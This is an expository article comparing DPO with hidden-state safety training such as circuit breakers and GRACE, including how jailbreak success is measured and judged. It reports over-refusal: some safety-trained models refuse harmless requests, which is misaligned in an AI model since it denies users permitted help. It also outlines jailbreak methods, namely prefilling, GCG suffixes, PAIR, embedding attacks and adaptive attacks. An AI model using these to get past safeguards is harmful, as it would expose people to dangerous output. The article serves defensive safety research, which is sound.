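# Training language models for safety on hidden states compared with preference training on output probabilities

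## Hidden states, output probabilities and how jailbreak resistance is measured

Developers use safety training to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. Most safety training scores the model's text. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method, raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to that of a rejected one. Newer methods score the model's hidden states, which are the vectors it computes while generating text. Some push the vectors of harmful and harmless text apart, some draw the harmful ones together, and some move the harmful ones away from their original positions.

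Models trained with either family of methods have to withstand jailbreaks, which are inputs built to make a model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. This problem is the starting point of the case for training on hidden states. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argued that training on outputs teaches a model to enter a refusing state, but that an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach the internal states that lead to harmful text. If they are right, a loss placed on those states should work even against unforeseen attacks. Judging the claim requires some knowledge of how a model turns text into probabilities and how researchers count jailbreaks.

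### From a token to a probability

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, write the computation of the next token $y_t$ from the earlier ones in three lines:

$$h_0 = \mathrm{Emb}(y_{<t}), \qquad h_l = T_l(h_{l-1}) + h_{l-1}, \qquad o = \mathrm{FFN}(h_L)$$

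In the sentence "She sat on the river bank", the embedding step, Emb, looks up a stored vector for the token "bank", a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is often 4,096. At first, this vector is the same as it would be in a sentence about loans. The first layer computes a correction, $T_1$, from this vector and those of the tokens before it, and adds it to the vector. The next layer does the same with the result, and so on through all $L$ layers (32 in Llama-3-8B, a model that appears often in this literature). During these updates, the vector at "bank" takes in information from "river".

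A *hidden state* is the vector for one token at one layer. Papers also call it an activation or an internal representation. Each layer adds a vector to the one it receives, so the hidden state at layer 20 equals the one at layer 10 plus what layers 11 to 20 added.

After the last layer, a final map turns the hidden state of the last token into one score for each entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, $z$, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

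$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The model draws its next token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Pooling and distance

An answer of 200 tokens in a 32-layer model leaves 6,400 hidden states behind. Some training losses compare them one by one. Others first make a single vector out of many, a *pooled embedding*. Pooling over tokens averages the states of one layer across the $T$ tokens of a text, and pooling over layers takes a weighted sum of one token's states, with weights $w_l$ that the designer fixes or the training learns:

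$$\bar{h}_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{l,t} \qquad\qquad \tilde{h}_t = \sum_{l} w_l\, h_{l,t}$$

A method can average hidden states over both tokens and layers to get one vector for the whole text. Pooling makes texts of different lengths easy to compare, but it can hide differences between them. If only the states of five harmful tokens in a 200-token answer shift, all by the same vector, the average shifts by a fortieth of that vector. Very different sets of states can also have the same average. For example, the pair (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has the same mean as the pair (0, 3) and (0, −3). In an unweighted average over layers, the layers with the longest vectors dominate.

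To say that two vectors lie close together or far apart, one has to choose a distance. The Euclidean distance, $\|a-b\|_2$, is the length of the straight line between them. Cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

measures only the angle: it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and the cosine distance is 1 minus this value. The vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) are 9 apart by the Euclidean measure and 0 apart by the cosine one. The choice has consequences in training. Zou and colleagues used a cosine loss to turn harmful states away from their old direction, and found that the lengths of those states often grew dramatically as well, although nothing in that loss concerned length.

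### What an adapter changes

Most of the methods in question leave the model's original weights alone and train a small addition. The usual one is the low-rank adapter, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. For a weight matrix $W_0$ that maps an input $a$ to an output, the adapted layer computes

$$W_0 a + BAa,$$

where $W_0$ stays fixed and training changes only $A$ and $B$. These two matrices are thin. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a typical case, with an inner dimension of 8 against a layer width of 4,096. The adapter then has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, where the full matrix has nearly 16.8 million.

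The term "frozen base model" can therefore mislead, because only the stored weights are frozen. Every hidden state from the first adapted layer upwards can still change, which can change the output.

### Which states a loss constrains

It is tempting to say that DPO changes what a model writes while the newer methods change what goes on inside it. That is wrong. Training adjusts each trainable weight according to the gradient of the loss, and the gradient of a loss on logits runs backwards through the whole network. For the hidden state at layer $l$ the chain rule gives

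$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_l} = \left(\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_l}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_L},$$

which is in general not zero. Logit-level training (supervised fine-tuning and DPO both belong here) thus alters hidden states in every layer that has trainable weights at or below it. Finding that the geometry has changed after some representation-level training does not, on its own, set that training apart.

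A loss on logits has the same value for any middle-layer states that lead to the same logits, so it doesn't directly constrain how layer 15 represents harmful text. A loss on layer 15 depends only on the states at that layer and sends no gradient to the layers above. Those layers work as they did before but receive unfamiliar input, and the output changes as a result.

Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers are a clear example of training on hidden states. They computed the loss from the hidden states at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters into layers 0 to 20, so the layers above kept their original weights. The loss doesn't specify any words for the model to write. When the team compared the hidden states of the original and retrained Llama-3-8B on the opening of a harmful answer, the states diverged sharply from layer 10 on but hardly at layer 5. The upper layers then determine whether the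 model writes a refusal or gibberish.

Training on hidden states could also fail to change a model's answers. If a loss drives harmful and harmless text far apart along a direction that the upper layers and the final map don't use, the answers will stay the same. Real networks presumably fall somewhere between this case and one where every shift in the middle layers reaches the output, and only an experiment can show where.

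The losses also differ in which tokens they cover. Preference training usually applies its loss only to the answer, so it affects the hidden states at the user's tokens only indirectly, because the answer's tokens depend on them. Zou and colleagues applied their loss to both the user's text and the answer. Many methods also combine the two kinds of loss. For example, Simko and colleagues add a term that keeps the output probabilities on harmless text close to the original model's. A controlled comparison of the two families would use the same data, adapters and amount of training, and change only where the loss applies. Without these controls, a hidden-state method's better score may be due as much to its training examples as to its loss.

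### Kinds of attack

The first jailbreaks were prompts that people wrote by hand, such as role-play scenarios that present a forbidden request as part of a story. Attackers have since automated much of the search for jailbreaks, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). In one approach, of which PAIR is the best-known example, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies. Another, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the target's gradients to find a string of tokens, often meaningless to a reader, that makes the target more likely to comply when added to the end of the request.

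The remaining two kinds of attack do not change the wording of the request. A prefilling attack supplies the first words of the model's answer, so that the model continues from what looks like agreement. An embedding attack optimises vectors that go directly into the first layer. These vectors need not correspond to any token in the vocabulary, so the attacker has far more possible inputs to choose from. The attack requires access to the model's weights, so it mainly threatens models that anyone can download.

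Zou and colleagues tested two ordinary safety-trained models before adding any defence of their own, and the scores show how much these differences matter.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Success on Mistral-7B-Instruct (%) | Success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | Queries | 57.8 | 12.4 |
| Hand-written prompts | Queries | 77.4 | 8.3 |
| Prompts rewritten by a model (PAIR) | Queries | 69.5 | 18.7 |
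| Optimised suffix (GCG) | Weights, or a suffix found on another model | 88.7 | 44.5 |
| Prefilled answer | Weights, or a service that allows prefilling | 95.0 | 84.9 |
| Input embeddings | Weights | 92.1 | 80.4 |

On Llama-3, the well-known hand-written jailbreak prompts succeeded less often than asking directly. Prefilling the first sentence of the model's reply, which requires no optimisation, succeeded more than 80% of the time.

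### Attack success rate and its judges

The figures in the table are attack success rates (ASR). Loosely, the ASR is the share of attack attempts that a judge scores as having produced harmful output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the unit is normally the goal, meaning the harmful request, and not the single attempt. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the common form. For $n$ requests $q_i$, up to $K$ responses $y_{it}$ to each, and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for success,

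$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\big].$$

The measured success rate depends heavily on $K$, the number of tries per request. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$, so an attack that works once in a hundred tries scores 1% with one try and about 60% with 90. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any jailbreak and used a language model to judge the responses. It counted no successes with one response per request, but counted half of the requests as answered when there were 100 responses to each. Other papers average over the tries, or count a request as broken if any of several different attacks succeeds, as *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes. Percentages reported under the same name in different papers may therefore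 measure different things.

The judge is the other source of trouble. The crudest kind looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts every response without one as a success, including nonsense. A second option is a trained classifier. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that appeared with tests of 18 attack methods on 33 models, comes with one that, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), approximates human judgements about as well as GPT-4. The judge can also be a general language model with written instructions. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) the instructions ask whether the response refuses ($r$ = 1 if so), and how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is on scales from 1 to 5. The score is

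$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

which gives 0 to any refusal and also to an answer that is wholly vague and unconvincing.

Different kinds of judges can score the same attack very differently. Nguyen and colleagues scored one translation-based attack at 96.0% when judging by refusal phrases and at 2.7% by the StrongREJECT criteria. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran six judging procedures on the same underlying model and found that their agreement with human labels still differed substantially, so the choice of model does not fully explain the disagreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges become less reliable when the attacks change.

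Using one judge throughout does not make a comparison fair, as Chouldechova and colleagues show with a short calculation. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

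In one example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. One system scores 60% and the other 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them. This matters for hidden-state methods because some of them make a model produce garbled text where a DPO-trained model would politely decline. A judge that misclassifies garbled text will distort the comparison.

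A model can also get a low ASR by refusing everything, so careful researchers report how it does on harmless requests. Zou and colleagues tested R2D2, a Mistral model trained against GCG. It refused 10.6% of 500 harmless requests from real users, compared with 2.0% for the original model.

### Fixed and adaptive evaluation

The simplest test of a defence replays a fixed collection of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. A slightly harder test runs a standard algorithm such as GCG, which finds new strings for each model but takes no account of how the defence works. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs or tunes the attack against it.

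Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much the results of these tests can differ. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using methods adapted to each defence: gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search over prompts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their success rate was above 90% against most of the 12. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

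Fixed sets of attacks make a defence look stronger than it is because they are small and public. Designers can fit a defence to them, deliberately or not, while a real attacker can try attacks outside the set. An adaptive test gives much better evidence than replaying a fixed set because someone has looked for the defence's weak point. Even a strong adaptive test can only reveal failures, though, and cannot prove that a defence will hold.

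The weak point of defences built on hidden states is an input that draws out a harmful answer while producing hidden states that look like those of harmless text. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes attacks that search for such inputs. Standard GCG optimises only for the harmful answer, so a defence can do well against it without ever being tested on an input of this kind.

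## Preference training on outputs, and what it does to hidden states

Preference training on outputs often starts with pairs of answers to the same request. For a harmful request, one answer refuses and the other complies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler way to pursue the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model on human choices between answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly while staying close to the original model.

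### The DPO loss

The second stage of RLHF has a known best solution, and DPO exploits it. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and let $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it. The best model is then

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

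where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human choice, uses only the difference between two rewards, so that extra term cancels. This leaves a loss that needs no reward model. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\rho(y)$ for the log-ratio of an answer, which measures how far its probability has moved from the reference:

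$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the margin is $\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]$ and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\text{margin}), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Training starts with the model equal to its reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some steps the log-ratio is +2 for the refusal and −3 for the harmful answer. The refusal is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference, and the harmful answer about a twentieth as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.47. With $\beta = 0.5$ the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of about 0.08, so a larger $\beta$ lets the model reach a low loss while staying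 closer to its reference.

The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. In the example, $\sigma(-0.5)$ is 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start. Pairs the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

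Two properties of the loss matter for safety. First, it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so log-ratios of −4 for the refusal and −9 for the harmful answer would also give a loss of 0.47, even though the refusal has become 55 times less likely. Second, an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a fall of 3 can come entirely from the first token of the harmful answer. In that case, if the model still produces the first token, every later token is as likely as before.

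A model's behaviour may also stay the same even when the loss is low. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a DPO run on the first-generation model that reached a margin of 1.0 and a training accuracy of about 100%, yet the model's freely generated answers did not change. The margin compares two fixed texts, but the model's behaviour depends on which token it picks first. If a refusal initially has a probability of 0.1%, making it seven times as likely raises that to only 0.7%.

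### Small weight changes and a shift in activations

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of GPT-2 medium, an old 24-layer model, before and after DPO. They trained it on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit abusive text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

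Their explanation concerns the feed-forward part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). For a hidden state $h$ it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i g(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i ,$$

where each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, a value vector $v_i$ and an activation function $g$. The neuron compares the hidden state with its key and adds its value vector in proportion to the match. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear classifier that distinguishes toxic from non-toxic comments, and then searched for the value vectors that point in the same direction as the classifier. Many of these vectors promote swear words and insults.

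DPO left those vectors almost unchanged, and every weight vector in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the toxic neurons fired less, because the hidden states reaching them had moved out of the region that activates them. The shift was fairly consistent and came from many tiny weight changes in earlier layers. To test this explanation, the researchers multiplied the key vectors of only seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before training.

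Dampening toxic neurons explains only a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models that had not been trained for safety and set only chosen neurons to the activations they would have after DPO. The 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, but only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from the toxicity direction and the others moved towards it, for a net reduction in toxicity.

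Yang and colleagues then edited activations directly, without any training. On Llama-3.1-8B, one setting reduced toxicity to 0.183, compared with 0.241 for DPO, but worsened a measure of language quality. This is good evidence that the shift in activations causes the change in output. However, both papers measured abusive wording in continuations, and a model that avoids swear words might still comply with a request for a weapon.

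### Separation of safe and unsafe prompts

The closest evidence on refusals comes from Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They built an artificial language in which a prompt combines a task with an object. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, while "design a cycle" and "give the history of bombs" are safe, so a model has to consider the task and object together. They trained small transformers to follow such instructions, and then to output a null token for unsafe ones. For this last step, they compared three methods whose losses don't include hidden states: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and unlearning, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers.

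To measure the geometry, they took the average activation of safe prompts, $\mu_S$, and of unsafe prompts, $\mu_U$, and computed for each prompt with activation $a$

$$\tau = \|a-\mu_U\|_2 - \|a-\mu_S\|_2 ,$$

which is positive for a prompt nearer to the safe average. Safety training pushed the two groups apart, most clearly in the deeper layers, and DPO and unlearning pushed them further than supervised fine-tuning did. The unsafe group also became elongated. One direction came to hold nearly 62% of its spread, compared with 12% for the safe group.

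Jain and colleagues subtracted the old weights from the new and found a small difference that acted strongly on unsafe prompts and hardly at all on safe ones. Its effect lay mostly in directions that the original weight matrix could not produce. Adding more than the full difference to the old weights made the models from supervised fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks without harming their behaviour on safe prompts.

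A comparison of the pretrained Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with their chat versions showed a similar separation. This comparison is less controlled because the chat versions had instruction training as well as safety training.

DPO's wider separation came with better resistance in the artificial setting, where attacks were harder to build against DPO than against supervised fine-tuning. Jailbreaks still often succeeded against one DPO model, with rates ranging from 31.5% for the weakest kind to 97.2% for the strongest. The activations of successful jailbreaks lay close to those of safe prompts, and the weight difference barely acted on them. Some of this resemblance is to be expected, because Jain and colleagues analysed only the successful attacks, and a model that answers a prompt normally probably processes it much like other prompts it answers.

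### Safety that covers only the opening tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found another weakness, which depends on the position in the answer. They fed harmful answers to safety-trained chat models and to the pretrained models they were built from, then compared the two next-token distributions at each position using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the pretrained one would.

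They also showed how little a model needs to change to look safe. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful output for 68.6% of harmful requests. When they began the model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%.

Ordinary training data encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning do not refuse halfway through a harmful explanation, so the data contain no examples of this. RLHF scores answers that the model generates, and a model that opens with a refusal almost never generates the later part of a harmful answer. DPO's loss also permits this shortcut, since the first token alone can account for the whole log-ratio.

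*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the weakness at later positions not only to the data but to autoregressive training itself, in which a model learns each token given those before it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) formalizes this argument by bounding the share of the gradient that comes from late positions, and concludes that it stays small throughout training for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Intuitively, late tokens contribute little gradient because the model already predicts them well. The rest of a refusal is easy to predict after "I cannot", and so is the rest of a harmful answer after a compliant opening.

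### Refusals that begin after a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues' remedy keeps the loss on the output and changes the examples. They built 256 triples of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained the model to produce the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

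Half of the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model on its own earlier answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$. This is a retain loss, which penalizes the model for moving away from the original model on harmless text. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2. Both terms are ordinary cross-entropy, as in supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment is evidence for output-level training in general, not for DPO in particular.

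The model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already been trained for safety. The table gives attack success rates as percentages, labeled by request set where the team used two.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens prefilled | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG suffix (HEx-PHI) | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG suffix (AdvBench) | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9 | 11.3 |
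| Varied sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The divergence from the pretrained model also rose at later positions, so the training affected more than the start of the answer. The model became slightly less useful, with its win rate against a standard comparison model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The prefilling result is the most striking, but it was also the easiest to obtain, because the tests prefilled 5 to 40 tokens, well inside the range covered in training. GCG, for which the training contained no examples, still succeeded on nearly a fifth of the requests. Even so, the experiment weakens the argument that a loss on outputs can affect only the decision to refuse, since with suitable examples such a loss also affects what the model does after that decision has gone wrong.

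Later work found that changing the training schedule can also strengthen the effect of preference training on later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged training schedule and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 under standard DPO to 9.0 under the staged schedule, and resistance to prefilling improved. In *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026), a DPO baseline without such measures still gave steadily more harmful output as the harmful prefill grew longer.

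Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so developers can plant the bad opening in that reasoning. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this in half of the training data. It pairs harmful requests with unsafe reasoning and harmless ones with needlessly cautious reasoning, so the model is also trained to recover when it starts towards an unnecessary refusal. The same procedure generated the openings for training and testing, so the test favours the method. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) combines harmful openings with interference in the model's layers during training.

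### Output-level training against newer jailbreak tests

How well a model resists jailbreaks after output-level training depends heavily on the loss. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used 4,000 jailbreak prompts to train three models, either with DPO on pairs of safe and harmful answers or with supervised fine-tuning on the refusals alone. They measured attack success on WildJailbreak, a separate collection of jailbreaks, and general knowledge on the multiple-choice test MMLU. These training runs used only safety data.

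| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR | MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | MMLU | Mistral-7B: ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 40.05 | 70.43 | 18.30 | 54.48 | 56.70 | 56.81 |
| DPO, all weights | 15.95 | 69.98 | 6.45 | 11.83 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| DPO, adapter | 29.40 | 70.20 | 11.15 | 54.40 | 40.00 | 55.12 |
| Refusal fine-tuning, adapter | 7.80 | 69.47 | 0.45 | 53.49 | 7.15 | 53.36 |

The Mistral model with full DPO is nearly impossible to jailbreak, but it is also useless, with an MMLU score far below the 25% that guessing would give. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that such models often refuse harmless requests. When the models were trained with adapters, which limit the damage, plain refusal training cut attack success much more than DPO did in all three models. A hidden-state method that outperforms DPO may therefore still do worse than refusal training, which also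 trains on outputs.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) gave DPO and three steering methods the same safety data, which few other comparisons do, and found that DPO was much better at preventing jailbreaks. Steering alters hidden states while the model runs, rather than training weights with a loss on hidden states. Averaged over three models, DPO cut the success rate of AIM, a well-known role-play jailbreak, from 41.1% to 2.7%, while the best steering method cut it only to 30.8%. On prompts that forbid the model to use the language of refusal, DPO cut the success rate from 28.8% to 1.7%. DPO also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 20.5% to 27.7% on a test designed to provoke such refusals.

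These are fixed jailbreak templates, so the low figures do not show how DPO would fare against an attacker who adapts to it. The DPO models also lost most of their protection when Guan and colleagues fine-tuned them on ordinary, harmless instructions, with AIM's success rate climbing back to 43.6%. After the same fine-tuning, AIM's success rate against the models without DPO rose to 73.5%, so DPO kept part of its advantage.

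Qi and colleagues also addressed that problem at the output level. They fine-tuned with a loss, partly inspired by DPO, that penalises each token's departure from the safety-trained model, most heavily over the first five tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on a dialogue-summary dataset raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With their loss, the rate was 3.2% and the summaries were almost as good. This helps a company that runs a fine-tuning service, but anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune with an ordinary loss instead.

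### Whether DPO is blind to geometry

Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment*, write that defences such as DPO "remain blind to the latent geometry" and propose adding terms on hidden states. This is an accurate description of the loss, since the DPO formula does not include hidden states. *DANGERLENS* (2026) reports that models with matching refusal scores can still differ in how accessible hazardous concepts are in their internal states.

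The phrase is wrong as a description of the trained model. DPO moved hidden states away from toxic regions in Lee and colleagues' model and separated safe from unsafe prompts in Jain and colleagues' models. Khanna and colleagues' own measurements also show safe and unsafe groups separated after DPO, with centres 5.16 apart, but the centres of the safe and jailbreak groups were only 0.57 apart. Their evidence supports the narrower criticism that DPO can leave the hidden states of jailbreaks mixed in with those of safe texts.

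Even that may be partly due to the training examples as well as the loss. Jain and colleagues tested kinds of jailbreak that the safety training had not included. If the pairs contain jailbreak prompts, the DPO gradient also favours hidden states that let the model distinguish those prompts from safe ones. How much this helps is uncertain. Khanna and colleagues trained two models with DPO on pairs drawn from their own adversarial benchmark, and attack success fell by less than four points in each. Mou and colleagues also trained on jailbreaks, and DPO on safety data alone cut attack success by at least seven points in each of their three models. The two teams used different data and tests, so the results do not show why the reductions differed.

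It is also unclear whether jailbroken models lack separation between harmful and harmless text in their hidden states. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn deep inside an answer, and found that a linear classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless text using the hidden states at those tokens. Guan and colleagues found something similar in the DPO version of Qwen2.5-14B, after harmless fine-tuning had weakened its refusals. Jailbreaks succeeded against it half of the time, and a classifier that read hidden states and blocked the answers it flagged cut this to 4.2%. The hidden states therefore contained information that an answer was harmful even when the model wrote it.

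## GRACE: separating and merging pooled embeddings

DPO separates the hidden states of safe and unsafe text only as a side effect. Khanna and colleagues argue that training should aim for this separation directly. Their method, Geometric Representation-Aware Contrastive Enhancement (GRACE), combines a preference loss like DPO's with two penalties on pooled embeddings. A separation loss applies when the embeddings of safe and harmful answers are too close together, and a merging loss applies when those of two kinds of harmful answer are too far apart. They report that GRACE cut attack success by 35 to 39%.

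### Latent camouflage

The method rests on a claim about why jailbreaks work. Khanna and colleagues use the term *latent camouflage* for the case where an answer is harmful but its hidden states lie close to those of safe answers. With $\tilde h$ for the pooled embedding of an answer, the condition is

$$\|\tilde h_{\text{safe}} - \tilde h_{\text{adv}}\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon$, where "adv" stands for adversarial. On this account the model fails to refuse because its hidden states hardly distinguish the answer from a safe one.

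The GRACE paper makes two complaints about DPO besides its lack of any constraint on hidden states. DPO treats every pair of answers separately, so it ignores how one type of attack relates to another. It also holds the model close to a reference model, even when the reference gives unsafe answers.

Khanna and colleagues' main evidence for camouflage is that the centres of the safe and jailbreak answers are only 0.57 apart after DPO. However, two groups can have close centres and still be easy to separate. For example, if the safe answers are spread along the vertical line $x = 0$ and the jailbreak answers along $x = 0.5$, at the same average height, their centres are only half a unit apart, but the line $x = 0.25$ separates them perfectly. Khanna and colleagues state their goal as linear separability, but they use distances for both training and measurement. The success of Guan and colleagues'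 classifier also suggests that a jailbreak can work without erasing the distinction.

### Pooling over layers

GRACE computes an answer's pooled embedding by averaging evenly over the tokens and taking a weighted sum over the layers. The weight of layer $l$ is

$$\alpha_l = \frac{e^{a_l}}{\sum_{k} e^{a_k}}.$$

Each layer has a trainable number $a_l$, and the softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The numbers start out equal, so each layer in a 32-layer model begins with a weight of about 3%. If training raises one number by 3 and leaves the others unchanged, that layer's weight rises to about 39%. The weights are the same for every prompt, which Khanna and colleagues list as a limitation.

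In a 30-layer model, most of the weight went to layers 12 to 20. The early layers received almost none, and the weights of the last few were low and irregular. Khanna and colleagues conclude that a model represents intent and refusal in its middle layers, and that a method that uses only the last layer will miss much of this.

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), a team with several of the same members, reached a similar result in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*. They trained layer weights with the same separation loss, using a softmax variant that can set a layer's weight to exactly zero, and layers 11 to 24 dominated. They used the embedding only to score how well a model separates safe from unsafe text. Pooling and a separation loss can therefore produce well-separated clusters without making the model safer.

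### The separation and merging losses

Each training example for the geometric losses is a triplet of a safe answer $s$, an openly unsafe answer $u$ and a jailbreak answer $j$. The separation loss penalises a safe answer that lies within a margin $M$ of either harmful one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \max\big(0,\; M - \|\tilde h_s - \tilde h_u\|_2\big) + \max\big(0,\; M - \|\tilde h_s - \tilde h_j\|_2\big).$$

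The merging loss penalises the two harmful answers when they lie more than a tolerance $\delta$ apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{merge}} = \max\big(0,\; \|\tilde h_u - \tilde h_j\|_2 - \delta\big).$$

Khanna and colleagues set $M = 2$ and $\delta = 1$ and weighted all the losses equally. As an invented example, suppose a triplet in two dimensions has the safe answer at (0, 0), the unsafe one at (3, 0) and the jailbreak at (0.6, 0.8). The table gives the penalties for these positions and for those after the jailbreak has moved to (2.4, 0.8).

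| Pair | Distance at first | Penalty | Distance after the move | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Safe and jailbreak | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.53 | 0 |
| Unsafe and jailbreak | 2.53 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 0 |

The total falls from 2.53 to 0. At that point the gradient is zero as well, so the losses exert no further push.

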